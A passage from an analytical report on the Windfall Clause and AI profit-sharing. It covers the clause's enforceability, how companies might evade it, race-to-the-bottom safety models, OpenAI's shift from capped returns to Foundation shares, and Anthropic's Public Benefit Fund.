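These limits allow efficient breach, which means breaking a contract because the expected penalty costs less than keeping it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company would owe $250 billion in today's money if it earned a windfall, and its own researchers estimate an 80% chance of that. The expected cost of keeping the contract is 0.80 × $250 billion = $200 billion.

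Suppose the company breaks the contract early and a skeptical judge puts the chance of a windfall at 5%. Damages would be 5% of $250 billion, or $12.5 billion. Legal fees of $2 billion and lost goodwill of $20 billion would bring the total cost to $34.5 billion, so the company would save $165.5 billion even if it were certain to lose in court.

Breach is less attractive once the profits have arrived, but it can still save the company money. The company then owes the full $250 billion, and breach carries the same $22 billion in other costs. Because damages are meant to compensate, the most the company can lose in court is roughly what it already owed. Breach is therefore cheaper whenever the chance that a court makes the company pay is below (250 − 22) ÷ 250 = 91%.

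The contract could set a very large sum payable for breach, but English courts will not enforce a penalty that is "out of all proportion" to the injured party's legitimate interest. A distributor that had given little in return for the company's promise would struggle to justify a demand for hundreds of billions. The contract could instead state that the parties do not regard a windfall as remote speculation, which would stop the company from arguing otherwise, though a court might treat that statement as a disguised penalty.

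Alternatively, a panel of experts in AI, economics and law could set the damages. English courts rarely overturn such decisions. However, the company would push for skeptics on the panel, and it would always know more than the panel about its own progress. Regular disclosure to the distributor would help, though companies might not agree to it. The contract could also name specific performance as the main remedy. English judges probably wouldn't consider themselves bound by that, but it might discourage a breach.

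Promising shares instead of cash looks like the best way to make a windfall clause easier to enforce. English courts often treat shares in a private company as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over. Anyone can buy ordinary shares in a listed company, so a company such as Anthropic would have to promise a special class that isn't sold on the market. Shares also make it easier to prove whether the company kept its promise, because if the contract specifies a fixed number on a fixed date, nobody has to forecast profits to know whether the company delivered them.

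### Delaware's rule on penalties

Delaware courts also refuse to enforce penalties. Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for more than its market price, then tried to withdraw. The contract let Twitter collect the premium that its shareholders would lose if he broke the deal. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that Twitter could not enforce this term. The company itself would lose little if the sale fell through, so collecting the premium would amount to a penalty.

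Delaware's legislature overrode the decision with a law that took effect on August 1, 2024, but the law covers only merger agreements. In *Merger Remedies Unbound*, Aggarwal, Choi and Min argue that the new wording may prevent courts from reviewing some merger penalties at all. They also write that courts have become much more willing to enforce specific-performance terms in merger agreements as written.

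A Windfall Clause is not a merger agreement, so the ordinary penalty rule would still apply to it. The distributor would have one advantage over Twitter, because the payments belong to it and a breach would harm it directly. But compensation fixed in advance must not be unreasonably large. If directors had justified signing by estimating the expected cost at $649 million, the distributor would find it hard to defend a $250 billion charge for breach in the same contract.

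The aftermath of *Crispo* is good evidence that remedies matter to the people who sign contracts. *Contractual Remedies in Mergers* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) models a buyer who faces no damages and finds that it can abandon deals worth completing. The paper also examines 49 mergers that were pending at the time of the decision. Share prices of the Delaware targets fell relative to those of targets in deals under other law. About half of the merger agreements signed in the following year used other wording to protect the premium, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within nine months. The Windfall Clause has no comparable group of investors and deal lawyers to press for such a change.

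### Subsidiaries, dividends and sales

A company might also try to avoid paying without breaking the contract. Moving profits to a subsidiary would achieve little, because the clause counts subsidiaries' profits, and a parent's accounts already include the earnings of companies in which it owns a majority. The contract would need an extra rule for smaller stakes, because otherwise a company could put its best technology in a venture it owned 49% of.

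Early dividends would not help a company avoid paying much either. The schedule uses profit before dividends, so a dividend doesn't reduce the debt. It could hurt the distributor only by leaving the company without cash, and Delaware law allows dividends only from a company's surplus, after it has accounted for what it owes. Very high pay for owners who also work at the company would be more effective, because pay counts as a cost and lowers profit.

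The most serious problem is that a company could sell the technology to a buyer that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the company would gain nothing by doing so. In their example, the clause takes two-thirds of the technology's value, so if the technology is worth $3 trillion (an assumed figure), shareholders keep $1 trillion. The clause also takes two-thirds of the sale price, because that counts as profit. Shareholders would therefore come out ahead only if the buyer paid more than $3 trillion, and then the distributor would also get more.

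This works only if the sale price reflects the windfall. Suppose a controlling shareholder thinks one business unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall, but hardly anyone else does. The company sells the unit to a non-signatory for $100 billion of the buyer's shares and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. That is below the 2026 trigger of $128 billion, so if the seller has no other profit, it owes nothing. A few years later the unit earns $2.5 trillion a year. The clause would have taken $256 billion each year, but the distributor gets nothing, and the original shareholders share in the profits through the buyer. All the figures except the trigger and the payment on $2.5 trillion are assumed.

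O'Keefe and colleagues rely on directors' duties to shareholders to prevent a sale below value, but in this case the shareholders benefit. The distributor could sue for bad faith, but it would have to show what the unit was worth on the day of the sale, that this was enough to trigger the clause, and that the company knew or should have known it. To undo the sale, it would probably also have to show that the buyer acted in bad faith. A company can transfer intellectual property in a moment, so an order to stop the sale would usually come too late.

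The contract could forbid any sale of the company unless the buyer also signed, and wide publicity would make it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance. Giving the distributor shares at the start would work better, because it would then receive the buyer's shares like the other shareholders. But that would cost the company something immediately, and the low initial cost is the main reason to expect companies to sign.

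### Outspending the distributor

The AI researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020, in a critique later posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, that even a well-drafted contract might not survive a determined opponent with trillions of dollars. He imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits and estimated that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. In the "McLibel" case, the gap was less than a thousand to one, and two activists who defended themselves with about £30,000 still lost to McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million dollars.

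Leike called his numbers made up, and the $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative schedule. A company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $1.96 trillion in 2026, so it should pay no more than that to escape the obligation for a year. The ratio would still be almost 200,000 to one. But legal spending has diminishing returns, as a commenter on the critique pointed out, since a judge can hear only so many arguments. The distributor could also raise money when the dispute began, because investors would be willing to finance a strong claim to nearly $2 trillion. A single distributor could do this much more easily than billions of separate beneficiaries.

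Courts could be the weak point in enforcing the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with windfall profits might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in countries with strong legal systems, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures would help little if the company were more powerful than the state whose courts heard the case.

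### Whether signing would make AI safer

O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to gain goodwill and face less risk that a government will seize their profits. They mention Union Minière, a mining company that made a fortune in the Belgian Congo from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

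In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that companies have another reason to sign, because the clause could make a race between them less dangerous. They build on a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each company has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that company wins. Safety slows development, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" measures how much companies mind losing. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own.

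Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 above the runner-up's and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up's expected value from losing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which would make the expected value of winning just under 0.2, so it doesn't try. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by overtaking it. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

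The Windfall Clause makes losing less bad, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes the loser may also value. The next table assumes that every company values a donated dollar at 70 cents. With half the prize pledged, a safe win is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.85 and a safe loss 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60. The runner-up stops trying to overtake when the leader's safety, *s*, satisfies 0.60 × *s* = 0.85 × (*s* − 0.2), which gives *s* = 0.68.

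| Share of prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 18% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 68% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The leader is better off giving away two-thirds of its prize than keeping all of it, because the prize is then much more likely to survive. The illustrative schedule would take roughly 18% of a profit equal to 10% of GWP, and the 18% row shows only a slight improvement in safety.

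Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing before they know who is ahead. In their standard example, with two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, each company expects a payoff of 0.58 without a clause. If both pledge the whole prize, the race becomes completely safe, and each expects a payoff of 1 minus its dislike of the donations. Both therefore gain from signing if that dislike is below 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

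In the same model, companies also have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the expected payoff is only 0.33, so a company gains by signing as long as its dislike of donating the money is below 0.67. Companies would then sign even if they would rather see a rival win than see the money donated.

The paper's third finding is that companies would rarely want to leave the agreement once they learned who was ahead, which would make early promises credible. This looks too optimistic. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can be completely safe without any clause, and it loses money by keeping its pledge. In the standard two-company example, this happens in (1.5 ÷ 2)² = 56% of races. The company that ends up owing the money would often be better off without the contract, so a court would still need to be able to enforce it.

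The model also assumes that the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed. That condition protects signatories from being undercut, but it lets one holdout block the whole arrangement, and leading developers now include companies in both the United States and China.

A more recent model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. When the winner takes everything, companies deploy AI too early for fear that a rival will deploy first. If two rivals share the prize equally, that pressure disappears and each can wait for proper safety testing. The paper suggests using a windfall clause to share the prize. But the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose pays the public, so a losing company would get little of the money.

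### Who controls the money

Both models depend on the losers valuing the donations. The forum writer Larks doubts that they would, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, they can spend 10% of the profits. If the clause takes half the profits and the chief executive decides where the donations go, they have 5% for themselves and control of another 50%. Larks thinks many would prefer that. Rival executives, who often have very different politics, would then have more reason to race, since if they lost, an opponent would spend trillions on causes they dislike.

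In the race model, suppose half the prize goes to donations that the winner controls and values as much as its own money, while the loser values them at only 30 cents on the dollar. A safe loss is then worth 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40, compared with 0.50 without a clause. The leader's safety falls from 0.40 to 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 0.33.

O'Keefe and colleagues outline three possible distributors, all separate from the company, so the chief executive would not control the money under their plan. Larks replied that, to their knowledge, no company had set up a binding trust for this purpose, and that managers would have great influence over the makeup of any trust they did create. Larks proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. That would answer most of the objection and give the distributor a clearer claim in court.

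### No signatories by December 2026

In May 2020, a user of the prediction site Metaculus asked whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by 2025. The 121 participants put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. No company has publicly adopted the clause since then. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026) still treated the Windfall Trust as a proposal.

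Anthropic's pledge of 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund is the nearest thing to a Windfall Clause (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). The pledge has no profit trigger, so the fund's stake would not depend on a windfall.

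## OpenAI: from a cap on investors' returns to a foundation's shares

In 2019, the year O'Keefe and colleagues first published the Windfall Clause, OpenAI adopted a windfall rule that limited what investors could earn and promised everything above the limit to a nonprofit. OpenAI abolished the rule in October 2025, before the company had any profits to share, and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

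### The 2019 cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns from the company up to a cap. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. For example, if an investor put in $10 million and its share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, it would keep $1 billion (100 × $10 million) and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. The marginal rate going to the nonprofit was therefore 0% up to the cap and 100% above it, compared with a top rate of 50% in the Windfall Clause.

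The University of Michigan, for example, invested $20 million in OpenAI at least three years before the release of ChatGPT. Court documents list a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion for the university, 100 times its investment, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

OpenAI also tried to keep investors away from decisions about payouts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on payments to investors and employees. But OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

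### Lower caps, and a reported plan to raise them

The well-known 100-times cap covered only the first round. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. Microsoft, which invested later in 2019, was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019). By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

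Microsoft's figures fit that description. It had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about 7.1 times its investment. The $92 billion was probably Microsoft's cap, since Michigan's target equaled its cap.

The same forum post cites 2023 articles in The Information and The Economist reporting that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this when the post appeared. If it was true, a cap of $92 billion would grow to $570 billion after ten years (92 × 1.2¹⁰) and $1.4 trillion after fifteen. An investor would reach its cap only if its returns grew faster than the cap did, so the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its money.

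### What replaced the cap

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. Every owner now holds ordinary shares with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

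The Foundation's shares have gained value since then, but its percentage has probably fallen. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If the $852 billion includes the new money, the earlier owners kept (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 85.7% of the company. If the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares, its 26% stake became 0.26 × 0.857 = 22.3%. At the latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake is worth 0.223 × 1,250 = $279 billion, before any dilution from later share issues.

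### The warrant

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain shares later at a price fixed in advance. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, by October 2040. A tenfold rise over that period is a gain of 16.6% a year.

Three numbers determine what a warrant like this pays: the number of shares it covers (*N*), the fixed price (*K*) and the share price on the final day (*S*). The holder has the right to buy something worth *S* for *K*, so it gains *S* − *K* on each share. If the company pays that gain in shares instead of asking for cash, then:

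- if *S* is above *K*, shares received = *N* × (*S* − *K*) ÷ *S*
- if *S* is equal to *K* or below it, shares received = 0

OpenAI has not published a formula, but it says the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price ends above the fixed price, *K*. That matches the version in which the Foundation pays no cash. If it had to pay cash, it would get the same number of shares at any price above *K*.

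All the figures in this example are invented except the 26% and the tenfold trigger. OpenAI starts with 5 billion shares worth $100 each, of which the Foundation owns 1.3 billion, or 26%. The warrant covers 500 million shares at a fixed price of $1,000 each, and OpenAI issues no other shares in the meantime.

| Share price in 2040 | Shares received | Worth | Foundation's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
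| $1,000 or less | 0 | $0 | 26% |
| $1,250 | 500m × 250 ÷ 1,250 = 100m | $125bn | 1,400 ÷ 5,100 = 27.5% |
| $2,000 | 500m × 1,000 ÷ 2,000 = 250m | $500bn | 1,550 ÷ 5,250 = 29.5% |
| $5,000 | 500m × 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400m | $2,000bn | 1,700 ÷ 5,400 = 31.5% |

Above the trigger, the Foundation's share of each additional dollar of company value rises from 26% to 32.7% (1,800 ÷ 5,500), a small increase compared with the old jump from 0% to 100%.

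As OpenAI describes the warrant, its payout depends on the share price when it expires. If the shares rose twentyfold by 2035 but had fallen back to nine times their starting price at expiry, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant. The price is now about (730 ÷ 500) × (1,250 ÷ 852) = 2.1 times its October 2025 level, using the valuations before and after the March round and ignoring shares issued to staff. It would have to rise by about 12% a year to pass ten times that level before the warrant expires.

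OpenAI has not said how many shares the real warrant covers. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out the omission at the time. A stock market listing would normally make the terms public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*) but has since delayed it.

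The Foundation's first tax filing since the change shows that it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth about $539 billion. The right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share, so the warrant must cover at least 26.8 ÷ 539, or about 5%, of OpenAI's shares. The true figure is probably higher, because a right that pays only after a tenfold rise should be worth much less than a share.

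One report conflicts with the formula. According to Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, The Information's source said the Foundation could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion. But that is ten times the October 2025 valuation, and because OpenAI has issued new shares since then, the price of each share would have risen less than tenfold, so the warrant would pay nothing under the formula. Either the source was imprecise, or the terms are more generous than OpenAI's description suggests.

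### Caps and shares compared

Suppose investors' caps total a hypothetical $200 billion, and investors receive all of OpenAI's value until they reach those caps. The nonprofit then gets any value above $200 billion. Under the new rule, it gets 26% of the company's total value. The two amounts are equal when the company is worth about $270 billion (200 ÷ 0.74).

| Value of the company | Nonprofit under the caps | Foundation's 26% |
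|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $0 | $26bn |
| $270bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| $500bn | $300bn | $130bn |
| $1,250bn | $1,050bn | $325bn |
| $5,000bn | $4,800bn | $1,300bn |
| $10,500bn | $10,300bn | $2,730bn ($3,100bn with the invented warrant) |

Shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is a modest success, because they would have paid it something in cases where the caps paid nothing. But the caps are far better for it if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is the outcome a windfall rule is meant for.

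Nobody outside the company knows the total of the real caps. The finance columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The break-even point would then be 272 ÷ 0.74 = $368 billion, and OpenAI was already worth $500 billion when it made the change. By simple subtraction, the nonprofit gave up 500 − 272 = $228 billion and received $130 billion.

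Mowshowitz thinks the loss was much larger, more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion, because most of OpenAI's expected profit lies in a few extremely good outcomes. For example, a hypothetical company with a 10% chance of being worth $5 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing would be worth $500 billion today, ignoring any discount for time. If investors' returns were capped at a total of $272 billion, the nonprofit could expect 0.10 × (5,000 − 272) = $473 billion. With 26% of the shares, it could expect 0.26 × 500 = $130 billion.

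This is a good argument if the caps were fixed. If they rose by 20% a year, everything depends on how fast the windfall came:

- After 5 years, the caps would total 272 × 1.2⁵ = $677 billion, and the nonprofit could expect 0.10 × (5,000 − 677) = $432 billion.
- After 15 years, they would total 272 × 1.2¹⁵ = $4,191 billion, and it could expect 0.10 × (5,000 − 4,191) = $81 billion, less than the shares would bring.

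Later investors' caps would lower both figures. The size of the nonprofit's loss therefore depends largely on a reported clause that OpenAI has not confirmed.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI argues that ordinary shares help it raise capital and attract and keep staff. When Altman announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would drop the caps, he said they had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. An investor who dislikes a cap can put money into a rival that doesn't have one. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had also told California's attorney general that many potential investors declined to join recent funding rounds. But OpenAI attributed their refusal to the nonprofit's role in governing the company, and the nonprofit kept that role.

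Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, had argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". That is right about a 100-times cap, since someone investing at a valuation of $500 billion would reach it only if OpenAI were worth $50 trillion. But a cap of seven times, close to what Microsoft seems to have had, would be reached at a valuation of $3.5 trillion, and people buying into OpenAI in 2025 may well have hoped it would be worth more than that.

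Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but he thinks this was no reason to lift the caps on money already invested. This is the strongest point against the deal, and Microsoft's stake illustrates it. The 27% stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, $43 billion more than the $92 billion target. At the latest valuation, with the same dilution as the Foundation, it would be worth 0.27 × 0.857 × $1,250 billion = $289 billion. If $92 billion was Microsoft's cap and it had stayed fixed, the $197 billion difference would have belonged to the nonprofit.

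OpenAI could not easily have left the cap on Microsoft's returns in place, because Microsoft had the power to block the restructuring. The new deal also caps the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft at $38 billion in total, according to a report in The Information cited by GeekWire.

Critics also question the basis for the Foundation's 26% stake. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value, and that a court or regulator could still require OpenAI to hand over more shares. OpenAI says the Foundation's board had independent financial advisers. That is weaker evidence than a published appraisal, which would have had to estimate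 the value of the caps.

### Who can enforce the arrangement

OpenAI could drop the cap because the nonprofit entitled to the excess also controlled the company that would have paid it. OpenAI's board approved the new terms unanimously, and investors had good reason to agree. Under the Windfall Clause, a separate distributor would hold the right to the money, so a company that wanted to drop its commitment would have to persuade the distributor or fight it in court. At OpenAI, the only outsiders with clear authority to object for the public were the attorneys general of California, where it is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, because state attorneys general supervise charities and their assets.

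Both let the deal proceed on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of them:

- The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class N.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' money.
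- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights.

Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

These terms protect the Foundation's control much better than its money. The agreement does not mention the warrant or set a minimum for what the Foundation must keep or spend. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors, because the Class N stock is separate. The Foundation must carry out its charitable purpose, so an attorney general could sue if it did nothing with its wealth, but the agreement contains no figure a court could use to decide how much is enough.

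The Foundation is awkwardly placed to enforce anything against the company because their boards overlap. At the start, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If the company disputed the warrant in 2040, directors on both boards would have to decide whether to sue a company they help to run. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen has called the nonprofit's control "illusory". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, is less pessimistic. He told Obsolete that Foundation directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce.

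The two boards have become only slightly more separate. Two business executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both in July 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In September, the Foundation announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had joined its board and become only a non-voting observer on the company's. He and Kolter make two Foundation directors without a vote at the company, the number Delaware had required within a year. California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy.

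### What the Foundation has pledged and paid

US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. If the rule did apply, it would require a payout of about $8.35 billion a year, based on the $167 billion the foundation held at the end of 2025.

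Its actual spending has been far smaller. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had nearly stopped making grants. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when its operations moved to the new company, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first round of grants was "an embarrassingly small amount of money".

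The Foundation's largest promise is $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for limiting the harm AI might do. It announced the promise with the restructuring but by December 2025 had not said how quickly it would spend the money. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early payments toward the $25 billion. Some of the $1 billion would go to programs on jobs and the economy and to community groups.

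In the eight months to early December 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The approvals are on schedule and include $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, announced in October. Still, $1 billion is 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets, and at that pace the $25 billion would take about 17 years to hand out.

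The Foundation will probably have to sell OpenAI shares to make larger grants. Raising the whole $25 billion would take about 9% of its holding at the latest valuation ($25 billion of $279 billion). Because the listing has been delayed, the Foundation would have to find private buyers.

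## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own plan on October 18, 2026, a month before it listed on the stock market. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares. The board could add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", but the fund has no right to that extra 2%. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns, whereas OpenAI's Foundation owns its shares and its warrant.

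Anthropic already does work that it regards as a public benefit, such as safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. It keeps this work inside the company because the work also has commercial value. The fund is for giving that has no commercial value, and the only example Anthropic gives of people it might help is workers who lose out to AI.

### From the announcement to the listing

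The plan needed stockholders' approval, which they seem to have given. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report from after the listing, reports that the fund has received nearly 850 million shares. It mentions no vote, so the approval is inferred from the share transfer. A vote was unlikely to fail, because the founders have held a majority of the ordinary votes since the listing.

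Anthropic had about 16.9 billion shares at the end of September, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, so the fund's 850 million shares were a 5% stake. The company then sold 956 million new shares to the public at $83 each, and more to companies such as Google and Nvidia. The sale valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), which implies about 18 billion shares. Unless the board added shares to the fund, dilution has cut the fund's stake to about 4.7%. The fund's 850 million shares were worth $71 billion at the offer price and $107 billion at the December 4 close of $126.

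Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the plan. UA.News gives it as the offer price of $83, which puts the first trigger at 1.5 × 83 = $124.50. The stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, its second day of trading, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Two weeks later it closed above the trigger. If UA.News is right about the baseline and a single day's closing price is enough, the board can already choose whether to add another 2%, which would be about 360 million shares worth $45 billion.

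No payment from the fund has a published date. UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic announced that money in June, four months before the fund, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco after the listing, but a company representative told TechCrunch that money did not come from the fund either.

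With no dividend planned, the fund would have to sell shares or hand them over. Selling 4% of its $107 billion stake in a year, for example, would raise about $4.3 billion. That is about $13 each for an assumed 340 million Americans, or $4,300 each for an assumed one million displaced workers. The payment per person therefore depends heavily on which "specific populations" are chosen, and Anthropic hasn't said which ones it has in mind.

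### Two ways to count the steps

The announced formula has two possible meanings, and they give very different results if the company grows a lot. Each 50% rise might be measured from the previous step, so that the steps compound, or every rise might be measured from the original baseline. Write *m* for the company's value divided by the baseline, and *n* for the number of steps it has passed:

- if steps compound, *n* is the largest whole number for which 1.5ⁿ is no greater than *m*
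- if steps count from the baseline, *n* = (*m* − 1) ÷ 0.5, rounded down
- either way, the fund's stake is 5% + (2% × *n*), assuming the board adds the full 2% every time

Suppose the company's value rises tenfold. If each 50% increase compounds, 1.5⁵ is 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is 11.4, so the company has passed five steps and the stake is 5 + (2 × 5) = 15%. If each step is 50% of the baseline value, the company has passed 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 steps and the stake is 5 + (2 × 18) = 41%.

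The next table assumes a baseline of $1.5 trillion and ignores dilution from other share issues.

| Company value | Stake if steps compound | Worth | Stake if steps count from the baseline | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5tn (1×) | 5% | $75bn | 5% | $75bn |
| $2.25tn (1.5×) | 7% | $158bn | 7% | $158bn |
| $3tn (2×) | 7% | $210bn | 9% | $270bn |
| $4.5tn (3×) | 9% | $405bn | 13% | $585bn |
| $7.5tn (5×) | 11% | $825bn | 21% | $1,575bn |
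| $15tn (10×) | 15% | $2,250bn | 41% | $6,150bn |

Anthropic's share price has already risen nearly fifteenfold in 20 months, from the equivalent of $5.61 in March 2025 to $83 at the listing, according to Protos' figures. A tenfold rise is therefore less far-fetched than it sounds, even though it would make the company worth about 12% of a year's gross world product. If the fund had started in March 2025 with a baseline of $5.61, it would have been entitled to consider six steps if they compound, for a stake of 17%, or 27 steps if each is measured from the baseline, for a stake of 59%.

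The published wording doesn't specify whether each step is measured from the baseline or from the previous threshold, though "above a set baseline" slightly favors the first reading. UA.News words the rule in much the same way and calculates only the first threshold, $124.50, which is the same on both readings. The second threshold would be $166 if steps are measured from the baseline and $186.75 if they compound.

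Counting from the baseline produces results a board would be unlikely to accept. As the company's value rose from 9.5 to 10 times the baseline, or by $750 billion, the fund's stake would go from 39% of $14.25 trillion to 41% of $15 trillion. That is a gain of about $593 billion, a marginal rate of 79%, far above the Windfall Clause's top rate. Beyond about 12.5 times the baseline, each step would take more from the other stockholders than they had gained from the growth. If the steps compound, the marginal rate over the fifth step is only 19%. So either Anthropic means the steps to compound, or it expects the board to stop adding shares at some point.

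The terms are also unclear on smaller points. If "2%" means new shares equal to 2% of existing shares, each issue also enlarges the total, and the stake after five steps is 1 − (0.95 ÷ 1.02⁵) = 14.0% instead of 15%. After eighteen steps it is 33.5% instead of 41%. "The company's value" is also ambiguous, because selling new shares raises a company's value by the amount of cash it takes in. If Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion and sold another $750 billion of stock at an unchanged price (assumed figures), its total value would rise by 50% but existing owners would gain nothing. A trigger based on the share price, as in UA.News' account, avoids this. Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the thresholds in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

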